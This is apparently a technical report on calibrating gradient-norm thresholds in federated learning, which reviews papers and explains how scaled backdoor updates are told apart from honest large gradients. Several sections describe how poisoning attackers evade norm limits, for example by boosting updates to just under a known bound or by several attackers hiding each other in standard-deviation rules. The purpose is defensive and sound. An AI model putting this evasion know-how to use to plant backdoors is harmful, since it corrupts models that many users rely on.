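| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 | 0.683 |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 | 0.693 |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 | 0.696 |

At κ = 2.5 the system rejected 14% of updates from atypical sites but only 4% from typical ones, a difference that the average rejection rate doesn't show. As expected, tightening the bound did not help against sign-flipping. The comparison includes no scaled updates, so it measures how often a tight bound rejects legitimate updates but not how well it detects scaled ones. Raising κ from 3.5 to 5.0 barely changed the rejection rate, so the few remaining rejections probably have a cause other than the bound.

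### Five rules on the example round

The norms in the example round are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.6 (the honest worker with unusual data) and 40 (the attacker). Five common rules give different limits for this round. The quantile rule needs data from earlier rounds, so the table assumes the log-normal spread from above with σ = 0.5.

| Rule | Largest norm accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
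| Fixed multiple of the median, τ = 3 | 3.0 | Attacker |
| 99th percentile of past honest ratios | 3.2 | Attacker |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 41.9 | Nobody |
| Median plus three median absolute deviations | 1.45 | Attacker and unusual honest worker |
| Drop the f largest norms, f = 1 | 2.6 | Attacker |
| Drop the f largest norms, f = 2 | 1.2 | Attacker and unusual honest worker |

### Fixed multiples

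A fixed τ, such as SignGuard's upper limit of 3, is the easiest rule to understand. The operator knows before training starts how far a given number of attackers can shift the average, in units of N. But the false alarm rate changes whenever the spread of honest ratios changes.

Some systems set the limit at the median (τ = 1). Rejecting every update above the median would discard about half of them, so these systems shrink the larger updates instead. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median as its starting limit and, like SignGuard, relies on an honest majority.

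Even τ = 1 does little against an attacker that does not scale up its updates. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) tested a limit at the median among other existing defences. The workers adapted CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training only a short set of input vectors called a prompt. A quarter of the workers added a barely visible pattern to some of their training images and changed the labels of those images to one the attacker chose. The table shows how often the final model gave that label to test images with the pattern.

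| Dataset | No defence | Limit at the median norm |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 86.2% |
| Flowers | 41.7% | 22.0% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 37.5% |
| Food | 20.6% | 17.2% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 22.5% |

The limit halved the backdoor's success on the flowers dataset but slightly increased it on two of the other datasets. Continuing to lower τ will therefore eventually harm honest workers while barely affecting attackers whose updates are of ordinary size.

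### Quantiles of past honest ratios

The operator can choose a false alarm rate and derive τ from it. If 1% is acceptable, τ is the value that 99% of honest ratios in earlier rounds stayed below. With σ = 0.5 that value is 3.2, which lets the honest update of norm 2.6 through. Using the 95th percentile would lower τ to 2.3, and that update would be flagged.

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) applies this rule to a score other than an update norm. The threshold is a quantile of scores from development runs without attackers. The operator computes it once before deployment and keeps it fixed.

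A high quantile is easy to corrupt if attackers took part in the rounds used to compute it. If 2% of the logged updates were very large updates from attackers, the 99th percentile is the ratio of one of those updates, and the threshold will let similar updates through. The median tolerates almost half of the data being malicious, while the 99th percentile tolerates less than 1%. The rule therefore needs rounds that the operator has good reason to believe were free of attackers.

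### Standard deviations from the mean

Another common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the mean is 5.01 and the sample standard deviation is 12.3. The limit is therefore 5.01 + 3 · 12.3, or 41.9, so the rule does not flag the attacker's norm of 40.

Sending a larger update would not get the attacker caught. Let d be the distance of the largest norm from the mean. The other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d, so their squares add up to at least d²/(n − 1). The sum of all n squares is therefore at least d² · n/(n − 1). Dividing by n − 1 gives the sample variance s², so

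d / s ≤ (n − 1) / √n

For n = 10, the right-hand side is 2.85, so no value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, and a three-deviation rule never flags an update. The attacker's norm in the example is 2.84 deviations from the mean, almost the maximum. If the server divides by n instead of n − 1 when it computes the variance, the maximum is exactly 3, which still does not exceed the threshold.

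A single outlier can exceed three deviations once there are at least 11 workers, but several attackers of equal size hide each other. With f attackers, the most that each can deviate is

√((n − f)(n − 1) / (nf))

If all attackers send updates of equal norm, that norm can be at most 1.90 sample standard deviations above the mean when two of ten workers are attackers, and 1.98 when ten of 50 are, so even a two-deviation rule misses them in both cases. In large rounds, a three-deviation rule misses such attackers once they make up a tenth of the workers.

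The rule works better if the mean and standard deviation come from clean rounds. The nine honest norms in the example have a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives a limit of 2.9. This limit would flag the attacker but not the unusual honest worker. Taking logarithms first is sensible because norms can't be negative and tend to have a long upper tail.

### Median absolute deviations

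A server can keep attackers from inflating the measure of spread by replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). The server takes the median of the norms, computes how far each norm lies from that median, and takes the median of those distances. In the example round, the median is 1.0 and the sorted distances are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1.6 and 39. The MAD is halfway between the fifth and sixth distances, or 0.15.

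A rule of three MADs accepts norms up to 1.0 + 3 · 0.15, or 1.45. The attacker is 260 MADs above the median, but the honest worker with norm 2.6 is also 10.7 MADs above it, so the rule flags both. The MAD describes only the middle half of the data. When most workers send very similar updates, the MAD is small, and an honest worker with different data looks extreme. The operator would need a multiplier of at least 10.7 to avoid flagging that worker. If the rule used logarithms of the norms, a multiplier of 7 would be enough, and the attacker would still be about 26 MADs above the median.

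For normally distributed values, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so three MADs is about two standard deviations, and a one-sided test at that distance flags around 2% of honest values. Some systems multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to put it on the same scale as a standard deviation, so operators who copy a multiplier from a paper should check whether the paper scales the MAD this way.

The rule can be written as a norm-ratio test with a threshold that adjusts to each round:

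τ = 1 + k · MAD / N

where N is the median norm and k is the multiplier. With k = 6 and the three log-normal spreads from the first table, τ would be about 2.2, 3.0 and 4.0 in large rounds, and the check would flag about 0.4%, 1.5% and 4.2% of honest updates. A fixed τ of 3 flags 0.013%, 1.4% and 8.5%, so the MAD rule keeps the false alarm rate steadier, though not constant. In exchange, attackers can cause a larger shift whenever honest updates spread out.

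Attackers can also widen the spread. In the earlier round, the honest norms were 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.6, and four attackers all sent larger updates. The three-MAD limit is 1.45 when calculated from the honest norms alone. Including the attackers raises the median to 1.9 and the MAD from 0.15 to 1.15, so the limit rises to 5.35, an increase by a factor of 3.7. A limit of three times the median rises from 3.0 to 5.7, a factor of only 1.9.

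An implementation must also handle a MAD of zero, which occurs when more than half of the norms are identical, for example because workers shrink their updates to a common size before sending them. The rule would then flag any norm even slightly above the median. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses the standard deviation instead, and flags no workers if that is also zero.

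### Dropping the largest norms

In *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) discard a fixed number of gradients instead of setting a numerical threshold. The server sorts the gradients by norm, discards the f largest and adds up the rest, where f is the assumed maximum number of malicious workers.

If the server discards the f largest gradients and there are at most f attackers, any malicious gradient it keeps is no larger than the largest honest one. If the server keeps a malicious gradient, at least one of the f discarded gradients must be honest, and that honest gradient is at least as large as every gradient the server keeps.

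Discarding the f updates with the largest norms gives a limit that follows the honest gradients without tuning, but the server discards f updates even when there are no attackers. In a round of 50 with f = 10 and no attackers, the false alarm rate is 20%. The largest honest updates will often come from the same workers, so those with the most unusual data may have little influence on the final model. If the server sets f too low, an oversized update can pass. With f = 1 and two attackers that each send an update of norm 40, the server accepts one of those updates at full size.

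Gupta and Vaidya prove that their method converges to the right answer under strong assumptions. The average error of the honest workers must have a bowl shape, and the same set of weights must minimise every honest worker's error. All honest gradients then shrink to zero as the model approaches that solution, and so does any malicious gradient small enough to survive. Attackers lose their influence exactly where the model should stop. The proof requires

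f / n < 1 / (1 + 2μ/λ)

where λ is the least curvature of the averaged error and μ limits how fast any honest worker's gradient can change. Since μ is never smaller than λ, the share of attackers must be below one third. If μ is ten times λ, it must be below 5%. A further assumption, that any n − 2f honest workers have enough data between them to determine the solution, gives a somewhat better bound.

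In one example, six workers, one of them malicious, fit a linear model with two parameters. The attacker knows the solution and every honest gradient. In each round it sends a gradient that pushes the model directly away from the solution and has the same norm as the second-largest honest gradient, so the server discards an honest gradient and keeps the malicious one. The model still converges. A variant of the method shrinks the f largest gradients to the next-largest norm instead of discarding them. Its stated bound can reach one half in the best case, but the paper leaves the proof for a later revision.

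Neural networks trained on data whose distribution differs between workers do not satisfy these assumptions. One set of weights rarely minimises every worker's error, so individual gradients stay large at the end of training, and malicious gradients of similar size can go undetected. Even with identically distributed data, small batches add noise to the gradients. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Machine Learning using D-SGD and Norm-Based Comparative Gradient Elimination* (Gupta, Liu and Vaidya, 2020) extends the proof to noisy gradients and shows that the model ends up near the solution, at a distance that grows with the noise.

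Their experiment trained a small network on handwritten digits with 40 workers, eight of them faulty. The faulty workers either reversed their gradients without changing the norm or trained on wrong labels. Dropping the eight largest gradients worked about as well as three established defences, including the geometric median. This took 0.57 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 for the geometric median. Neither fault scales up a gradient, so the experiment does not test the case the filter suits best. Even in a plain average, the 32 honest workers would outweigh eight reversed gradients of similar size, so it is hard to say how much the filter contributed.

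### An attacker who knows the limit

In 2019, Sun and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on choosing a norm limit. They trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwriting from 3,383 users with about 100 digits each. In each round, 30 users trained on their own data for five passes and returned the change in weights. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike in earlier tests, honest users could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s, which worked against the backdoor.

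The server limited the norm of each update to a fixed value M, which the attacker knew. The attacker trained its backdoored model while repeatedly pulling it back to within a distance M/β of the shared model, then multiplied the difference by the boost factor β, so the final update had a norm of at most M. The attack therefore works the same whether the server rejects oversized updates or shrinks them.

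Sun and colleagues compared norm limits of 3, 5 and 10 with one attacker in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of users. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A limit of 5 was not enough on its own, though adding a little random noise to the weights helped.

The range of workable limits was narrow. A limit of 2 would have affected up to a tenth of honest updates in most rounds, and a limit of 5 did not prevent the backdoor. The paper does not give the median norm, so the limits cannot be converted exactly to values of τ. If honest norms were log-normal with σ = 0.5 and a 90th percentile of 2, the median would be about 1.05. Limits of 3, 5 and 10 would then correspond to τ values of about 2.8, 4.7 and 9.5, and the limit of 3 would affect about 2% of honest updates.

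The attack was also less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of users, and backdoors that covered more people's handwriting were harder to plant. A limit that works in one setting may therefore fail against more attackers or an easier backdoor. Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing M and describe learning it from data as an open problem. Later attacks are stronger. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) reports that one adaptive attacker among 20 workers defeats any fixed limit loose enough to keep the model useful.

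### A MAD threshold in practice

Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025), in *Defending the Edge*, use a MAD rule in FeRA, a defence against backdoors. They call this part the norm-inflation filter, but it measures a model's behaviour rather than the length of its update. The server runs each worker's model on 64 images of its own and records the activations, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. It subtracts the shared model's activations on the same images and finds the direction in which the differences vary most. The variance in that direction, σ_i, replaces the norm. The ratio is

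r_i = σ_i / median(σ₁, …, σₙ)

and the filter flags worker i if

r_i > median(r₁, …, rₙ) + k · MAD

with k = 6 by default. The median of the ratios is 1 by construction, so the threshold is 1 + 6 · MAD. Variance grows with the square of a change, so if activations respond roughly in proportion to the weights, an update multiplied by 3 would raise this ratio by a factor of about 9. Thresholds for this filter therefore do not carry over to update norms.

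A second filter flags models whose activations vary unusually little and whose weights resemble another worker's. If either filter flags a worker, the server scales that worker's update down to a tenth of its size. In the main experiments, ten of 100 workers took part in each round, and at most 40% of those ten were attackers.

Obioma and colleagues tested how much the norm-inflation filter contributed on CIFAR-10 images with moderately heterogeneous data. Neurotoxin is an attack designed to make backdoors last. In Anticipate, another attack, the attacker chooses updates based on what other workers are likely to send. Backdoor accuracy is the share of images with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants.

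| Defence | Backdoor accuracy, Neurotoxin | Backdoor accuracy, Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.24% | 93.74% |
| Second filter only | 1.74% | 95.53% |
| Both filters | 1.35% | 1.84% |

The norm-inflation filter was decisive against Anticipate but made almost no difference against Neurotoxin, which does not depend on large updates. The comparison includes neither the filter on its own nor plain model replacement, the attack such a filter should catch most easily. In a separate test against the full defence, an attacker that shrank its update and imitated the direction of honest updates reached a backdoor accuracy of 10.92% on CIFAR-10.

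The paper also varies k under the Anticipate attack.

| k | Attackers flagged | Honest workers flagged | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 2% | 0.84% |
| 6 | 90% | 1% | 0.77% |
| 9 | 100% | 3% | 0.80% |
| 12 | 100% | 5% | 0.78% |

For a given set of ratios, raising k cannot increase the number of workers flagged. Here, though, the false alarm rate rises from 1% at k = 6 to 5% at k = 12, so either differences between training runs outweigh the effect of k or the labels are wrong. The paper describes k = 12 as the "aggressive" setting, with a lower threshold, which suggests some confusion about which way k moves the threshold. The defence seems to work across this range, but the results don't help in choosing k.

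### A calibration procedure

No threshold in these results suits every system, so the operator should measure the gradient-norm ratios of honest updates on its own model and data.

1. **Log norms in clean rounds.** Use workers that the operator controls or has reason to trust, with the same local learning rate, batch size and number of steps as in deployment. Compute N exactly as the live check will, and record each ratio with the round number and the worker's identity. The trusted workers' data should vary as much as everyone else's, or the log will understate the spread.
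2. **Fix a tolerable false alarm rate.** At 1%, a round of 50 honest workers produces a false alarm every other round on average. If false alarms are independent, a worker that takes part in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of at least one, so a single flag should not lead to a ban.
3. **Set τ at the matching quantile.** For a rate of 1%, use the 99th percentile of the logged ratios. In a log of 1,000 ratios, only about ten lie above it, and chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. Repeated updates from the same few workers carry less information, so the log should cover many workers.
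4. **Look at the rate for each worker.** An overall rate of 1% could mean that everyone is flagged occasionally or that one worker in 100 is flagged every time. The second case excludes that worker's data altogether.
5. **Compute the possible shift.** Put τ and the largest plausible f into fτN/n. If the result is too large, lowering τ will raise the false alarm rate above the level chosen in step 2. The operator then has to accept more false alarms or add a defence that does not depend on norms.
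6. **Recheck as training proceeds.** Suppose σ is 0.5 at first and the operator sets τ = 3.2 for a rate of 1%. If σ later grows to 0.8, the same threshold flags 7% of honest updates, or between three and four workers in a round of 50. The operator should repeat the measurement at several stages of training and after any change to the local training settings.

If the number of flags rises, the operator should repeat the measurement with trusted workers and raise the threshold τ only if their ratios have also spread out. The rise alone does not justify a higher threshold, because attackers can cause it by sending oversized updates.

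## Telling a scaled attack from an honest large gradient

Even a well-calibrated threshold flags some honest updates, so the operator must find out why a given norm is large. Unusual data, training settings, model instability, software errors and failing hardware can all produce the same ratio as an attack. To help distinguish these causes, the server can use other evidence, some of which it already has.

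### Unusual data, small batches and extra steps

A gradient tends to be large when the model fits the examples badly. As training proceeds, the shared model learns the patterns that most workers have in common, so their gradients shrink faster than those of a worker with rare patterns. If typical norms in the example round fell from 1.0 to 0.5 while the unusual worker's norm stayed at 2.6, its ratio would rise from 2.6 to 5.2.

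The batch size, the number of examples over which a worker averages its gradient, also affects the norm. Let G be the gradient averaged over all of a worker's data, V the variance of single-example gradients summed over all entries, and b the batch size. If the worker draws its examples independently, the expected squared norm of its gradient g is

E‖g‖² = ‖G‖² + V/b

The second term is noise. A batch c times smaller makes this term c times larger. If q is the share of the squared norm that comes from noise at the usual batch size, the norm grows by a factor of about

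√(1 + (c − 1)q)

| Share of noise (q) | Norm ratio, batch 4 times smaller | Norm ratio, batch 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

When noise dominates the gradient, a batch 16 times smaller gives a norm 4 times larger, which exceeds a threshold of 3. The smaller batch fails the check once noise makes up more than 8/15 (53%) of the larger batch's squared norm. The true gradient shrinks as the model converges, so a worker limited to small batches by its memory may pass early in training and fail later with the same batch size.

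Extra local steps also lengthen an update. Workers in federated learning often make a fixed number of passes over their data, so those with more data take more steps. In the earlier example, a phone with 100 examples took 25 steps, so a phone with 1,000 examples would take 250. Its update would be ten times as long as the first phone's if the steps all point the same way, and √10, or about 3.2, times as long if they are independent. Both ratios are above 3, even though the phone followed its instructions. The difference is smaller if the local model settles near a minimum, where successive steps start to cancel.

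The batch formula assumes that V is finite and that a typical batch gives a fair estimate of it. Gradient noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. A single example can then dominate a batch. Suppose a batch has 32 examples whose gradients all have norm 1 and are mutually at right angles. Their average has norm √32/32, or about 0.18. If one of them has norm 100, perhaps because its text is garbled or its label is wrong, the average has norm 3.1 and the ratio is about 18.

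*ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) examined the norms of the whole gradient while training a billion-parameter language model. Between steps 500 and 635, the norms had a heavier tail than a normal distribution and were skewed towards large values. Between steps 3,050 and 3,185, their distribution was more symmetric, though a test only just failed to reject normality (p = 0.051). Each norm was taken from a gradient averaged over 2,048 text sequences. A single worker averages over fewer, so its norms probably vary more.

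### Spikes in language-model training

The training error of a large language model sometimes jumps suddenly, which is called a loss spike. Some models recover unaided, while others diverge until the operator restarts from an earlier copy. Kumar and colleagues cite the report on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that had more than 20 spikes. After each one, its developers went back to a saved copy and skipped several hundred batches. The developers of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, needed 30 extra days to deal with spikes.

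Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaGC* that loss spikes coincided with abrupt changes in the gradient norm. They list four sources: bad data, hardware faults, low numerical precision and poorly chosen optimizer settings. They also produced spikes deliberately by changing two settings of AdamW, a common optimizer, and by running a normalisation layer in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic.

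A spike's effect on the ratio test depends on whether it affects one worker or all of them. Workers in data-parallel training share the same weights, so an unstable model can raise every worker's gradient norm in a round. The median rises too, and the ratios may stay close to 1. A garbled batch raises only the norm of the worker that received it, so that worker's ratio rises.

The largest published figure for gradient spikes comes from *SPAM* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which reports spikes up to 1,000 times the size of typical gradients in language models with 60 million to a billion parameters. *SPAM* divides a gradient's size at one step by its average size over all steps and counts scores above 50 as spikes. This score resembles the norm ratio but appears to apply to single entries of the gradient. In the earlier update with a million entries of 0.001, a thousandfold spike in one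 entry raises the norm only from 1.0 to 1.4, and it takes nine such entries to push the ratio above 3. The score also can't exceed the number of steps in the average, which was 1,000 in these runs, so the true ratio to a typical gradient may have been higher.

Huang and colleagues then set the spiking entries to zero while training a 60-million-parameter model, and the model's predictions improved. An honest spike can therefore do harm, and the operator loses little by suppressing it. The operator loses more by rejecting a worker with rare data, because the other workers may have no similar examples.

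### Software errors and hardware faults

Some software errors are indistinguishable from a scaling attack because they multiply a correct gradient by a constant. A worker that sums the gradients in a batch of 32 instead of averaging them has a ratio of about 32. Another common error occurs with loss scaling, where the worker multiplies the loss by a constant such as 1,024 to keep small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic. If the worker doesn't then divide its gradient by the same constant, its ratio is about 1,024. A ratio that stays close to a number in the configuration file strongly suggests such an error.

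Hardware can also return a wrong result without reporting an error. Wang and colleagues list silent errors in graphics processors among the common triggers of loss spikes, and replacing the machine as a usual remedy. The effect on the norm depends on which bit is wrong. The bfloat16 format, a 16-bit number format common in training, uses eight bits for the exponent. In an entry of 0.001, three of those bits are zero, and flipping one of them changes the entry to about 0.004, 0.26 or 3 · 10³⁵. In the million-entry update above, either of the smaller values raises the norm by at most 3%, while the largest raises it to about 3 · 10³⁵. A single flipped bit in a finished update is therefore unlikely to explain a ratio of 5 or 40, but a fault earlier in the calculation can spread to many entries and produce almost any ratio.

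### How often a flag means an attack

A worker that sends an update u with a ratio of 10 may have computed u honestly, or it may have computed u/10 and multiplied it by 10. Scaling does not change the direction, so the server receives the same vector in both cases. The server cannot distinguish them from that vector alone and needs other information, such as the worker's settings, history or data.

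The share of flags that are attacks also depends on how common attackers are. If a fraction p of updates is malicious, the check catches a fraction d of these, and the false alarm rate is a, then that share is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a)

Suppose 1% of updates are malicious, the check catches all of them, and the false alarm rate is 1.4%, as in the earlier example with τ = 3 and σ = 0.5. Among 10,000 updates, the server flags all 100 malicious ones and about 139 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 42% of the flagged updates are malicious. That share falls to 7% if 0.1% of all updates are malicious and rises to 89% if 10% are.

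A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it confirms 90% of the 100 attacks and 10% of the 139 false alarms. That leaves 90 attacks and about 14 honest updates, so 87% of the remaining flags are attacks. But suppose the second check compares gradient directions, and half of the false alarms come from workers whose unusual data also gives their gradients unusual directions. If the check confirms all of those and 10% of the other false alarms, about 77 honest updates remain, and 54% of the remaining flags are attacks.

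### Checks on existing records

The server can run the cheapest checks on numbers it already stores.

To check whether norms rose throughout the round, the server compares the round's median norm with the median in earlier rounds. A sharp rise suggests an unstable model or a change in training settings rather than a few attackers. This check matters most when the reference is a running average, which lags behind such a rise. A fixed limit can cause the opposite problem, missing unusually large gradients after norms fall. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a fixed limit of 1.0 shrinks a gradient of norm 1.2 when the average norm is 0.8. After the average falls to 0.2, the same limit passes a gradient of norm 0.9, which is 4.5 times the average. In their test at one learning rate, the model had 12 loss spikes without clipping, 6 with the fixed limit and none with a limit based on a running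 mean and standard deviation.

Their method updates these statistics with the reduced norm of each spike. They argue that leaving spikes out would pull the average too low and make later clipping too aggressive. A server that excludes rejected updates from its reference to guard against attackers faces the same bias when many of those updates are honest.

The server can check whether a worker's batch size and step count explain its ratio by dividing the observed ratio by the one expected from those settings. If noise makes up 90% of the squared norm at the usual batch size, the expected ratio for a batch 16 times smaller is 3.8. A ratio of 3.8 is ordinary for a worker using that batch size, but a ratio of 40 is more than ten times too high. Extra steps usually give a range of expected ratios rather than a single number, and ten times the usual number of steps can explain a ratio of up to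 about 10.

An attacker can claim a small batch to justify a large norm. If the server weights updates by batch size, this claim reduces the attacker's influence. Claiming a batch 16 times smaller allows a norm at most 4 times larger but cuts the weight by a factor of 16, so the attacker keeps at most a quarter of its former influence. Similarly, if the server divides each update by the claimed number of steps, the attacker gains nothing by overstating that number.

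Repeated flags point to a lasting cause, such as unusual data, a software error, a failing machine or a persistent attacker. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.4%, the probability of a worker being flagged three or more times in ten rounds would be about 0.03%. Where the operator controls the machines, it can move the worker's job to another one to distinguish a hardware fault, which stays with the machine, from unusual data, which move with the job. A worker flagged only once may still be malicious, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor.

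### Direction and the final layer

The server can also compare the directions of updates, either by computing the angle between an update and a trusted gradient or, as SignGuard does, by comparing the fractions of positive and negative entries. This takes more computation than the checks above, which use only stored norms, because the server must process every entry of the updates. Multiplying an update by a positive number changes neither the angle nor the fractions, so these tests can show that a worker trained towards a different goal, but not that it scaled up the result.

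An update with an ordinary direction but a very large norm therefore suggests a missing division or too many local steps. It could also come from a participant who wants its own data to count for more. An unusual direction is harder to interpret. Zawad, Ali and colleagues found in *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) that honest workers with heterogeneous data can overfit to their own examples and then resemble compromised workers. Attackers can exploit this to get past defences that compare updates for similarity.

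*DeMAC*, by Yang, Gu and He, instead uses the size of the gradient in the network's final layer. A worker that trains on a backdoor task produces large gradients because the shared model hasn't yet learned that task. In tests on handwritten digits, the final-layer norm after the first pass over the local data rose with the share of poisoned examples. The difference should be clearer once the shared model has nearly converged, because honest gradients are then small. However, an honest worker with rare data can also produce large gradients, for the same reason.

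Yang and colleagues claim that scaling an update does not affect this score. Their proof assumes its conclusion, because it uses the gradient at the unscaled weights both with and without scaling. If the server computes the score from the update it receives, multiplying the update by 30 also multiplies the score by 30. If the worker reports the score instead, an attacker can report a false one.

In the experiments, ten of 100 workers took part in each round, and the attacker used a boost factor of 30. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 3% to 8% of the images with the trigger when the workers' data were moderately heterogeneous, but on 99.98% when the data were most heterogeneous. This failure seems to come from the timing of the check rather than from the score. DeMAC starts removing workers only after the model's accuracy has stabilised, and the attack came before then. When the attack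 came 200 rounds later, the backdoor worked on only 2.4%. On the handwritten digits, a slightly looser condition for starting the check reduced the backdoor's success from 99.8% to 1.3%.

DeMAC also assumes that the server knows how many workers are malicious in each round, and it removes that number of workers, starting with the highest scores. The experiments therefore don't measure how well a threshold on the score would separate attackers from honest workers when the number of attackers is unknown.

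### Loss on held-out data

A server can apply an update to a copy of the shared model and check whether the loss on separate test data falls. This takes at least one pass over the test data for each update, so it usually requires more computation than comparing directions.

The server detects scaling better if it tests an update at full length than if it shrinks the update first. Suppose an attacker sends n(x − w), where x is a backdoored model that performs well on ordinary inputs. If the server divides the update by n before testing it, the resulting model is x, which passes. At full length, the resulting model lies n times as far from w as x does, and its loss will usually be very high. The full-length test also rejects an honest gradient that a software error has multiplied by 1,024. To investigate such a case, the server can shrink the update to a typical length and test it again. If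 the loss then falls, the direction is useful, but the update could still contain a backdoor.

#### Synthetic test data

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeFL, a method for servers that have no suitable data. In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the workers' models by similarity, averages the largest group and stores the resulting shared model. It then creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training on them for 15 steps moves one stored model close to the model from 15 rounds later. After that, it measures the loss of every worker's model on these examples, groups the losses and accepts the models in the largest group. The method therefore needs an honest majority whose losses are similar.

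The table shows the results against a scaling attack with 30% malicious workers. Accuracy is the share of workers that the server classified correctly, and the error rates are labeled as in the paper.

| Dataset | Accuracy | "False positive rate" | "False negative rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 94% | 7% | 6% |
| FEMNIST | 98% | 0% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
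| Tiny-ImageNet | 94% | 10% | 4% |

The false positive and false negative columns in the paper's table appear to be swapped. For FLTrust on FEMNIST, the table lists an accuracy of 82%, a false positive rate of 60% and a false negative rate of zero. But 70% of the workers were honest, so flagging 60% of them would reduce accuracy to 58%. Missing 60% of the malicious workers would give exactly 82%. Other rows show the same pattern. If the columns are swapped, SafeFL flagged up to 6% of honest workers and missed up to 10% of attackers. If only 1% of workers were malicious, a false alarm rate of 6% would mean that about one in seven flagged workers was an attacker.

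Dou and colleagues also describe a simpler version that rejects every worker whose loss is above the median. This rule rejects about half of all workers, so with 30% attackers its accuracy can't be much above 80%. The paper reports accuracy of 91% to 100% against the scaling attack, figures the rule as described can't produce. The results for the main version may be sound, but an operator should reproduce them before relying on them.

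#### A trial set and a malicious majority

Bant, from Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, uses a small set of real examples that the server holds, called the trial set. Let L be the loss on this set. For each update u_i, the server computes

θ_i = L(w) − L(w + u_i)

which is positive if the update lowers the loss. Each worker's weight ω_i is then a mixture of its previous weight and its share of the current improvement:

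ω_i ← ρω_i + (1 − ρ) · max(θ_i, 0) / Σ_j max(θ_j, 0)

An update that raises the loss has no influence in that round. Honest gradients can also raise the loss, because each comes from a small sample of data. The previous weight lets a worker recover quickly from one bad round.

Molodtsov and colleagues claim that the method needs only one honest worker, because the server judges each update against its own data instead of the other updates. Training is slower with fewer honest workers. In the main convergence bound, one term grows in proportion to the number of workers divided by the number of honest ones. If the honest workers' data differ, some error also remains however long training lasts.

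In one experiment, five hospitals trained a model to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. The trial set had 100 recordings from a public collection. The table gives F1 scores.

| Attack and share of malicious hospitals | No defence | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.811 | 0.800 | 0.830 |
| Wrong labels, 60% | 0.041 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
| Random gradients, 60% | 0.126 | 0.174 | 0.809 |
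| Honest average reversed and halved, 80% | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.676 |
| Little Is Enough, 40% | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.770 |

Bant performed well even when four of the five hospitals were malicious, which supports the claim about majorities, but none of the attacks was a boosted backdoor. A backdoored update small enough to keep the ordinary loss low could pass, because the trial set contains no examples with the trigger. An honest update may not pass if the worker's data differ greatly from the trial set, because it may help that worker's users without lowering the trial loss.

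### Recomputing the update

Recomputation comes closest to testing for scaling directly. The server repeats the worker's computation from the same weights, with the same data and settings, and compares its result with the update it received. If the server obtains v and the worker sent 40v, an attacker or a software error multiplied the update. If both results are equally large, the worker did the calculation correctly, and the update is large because of its data or settings. An attacker who poisoned the data but did not scale the update would pass.

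This check takes as much computation as the worker's original task. In the base-rate example, the server flags about 2.4% of updates, or roughly one in a round of 50, so recomputing only these adds little to the total computation. The main obstacle is access to the data. An operator that assigns the batches can repeat the calculation, but a federated server normally can't because the data stay with the workers.

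The results may not match exactly even when everyone is honest. Wang and colleagues removed a loss spike just by restarting training with the same data and random seed. The backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used routine for language models, gives slightly different results each time, and in some states of the model these tiny differences can trigger or avoid a spike. In PaLM's training, replaying the batch in which a spike had occurred also did not consistently reproduce it. The comparison should therefore allow for rounding and cover a single round from identical weights and optimizer state. Differences will usually be small for one gradient, but they can grow over many local steps.

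### From observations to likely causes

The table combines these checks. Several causes can produce the same observations, so the last column lists the main alternatives.

| Observations | Likely cause | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Norms rise across the whole round | Unstable model or changed settings | Attackers control about half of the round |
| Verified batch size or step count predicts the ratio | Small batch or extra local steps | Attacker who scales only up to the predicted ratio |
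| One high ratio, then normal updates; recomputation gives the same result | Noise or a bad example | Data poisoned for one round |
| High ratio in many rounds; direction differs from other workers in a consistent way | Unusual local data | Persistent backdoor attack |
| Ratio stays near a configured constant; direction is ordinary | Missing division in the software | Participant who wants more weight for its own data |
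| Norm is astronomically large; another machine gives a normal result | Hardware fault | Attack meant to stop training |
| Recomputation gives the same direction but a much smaller norm | Deliberate scaling | Software error |
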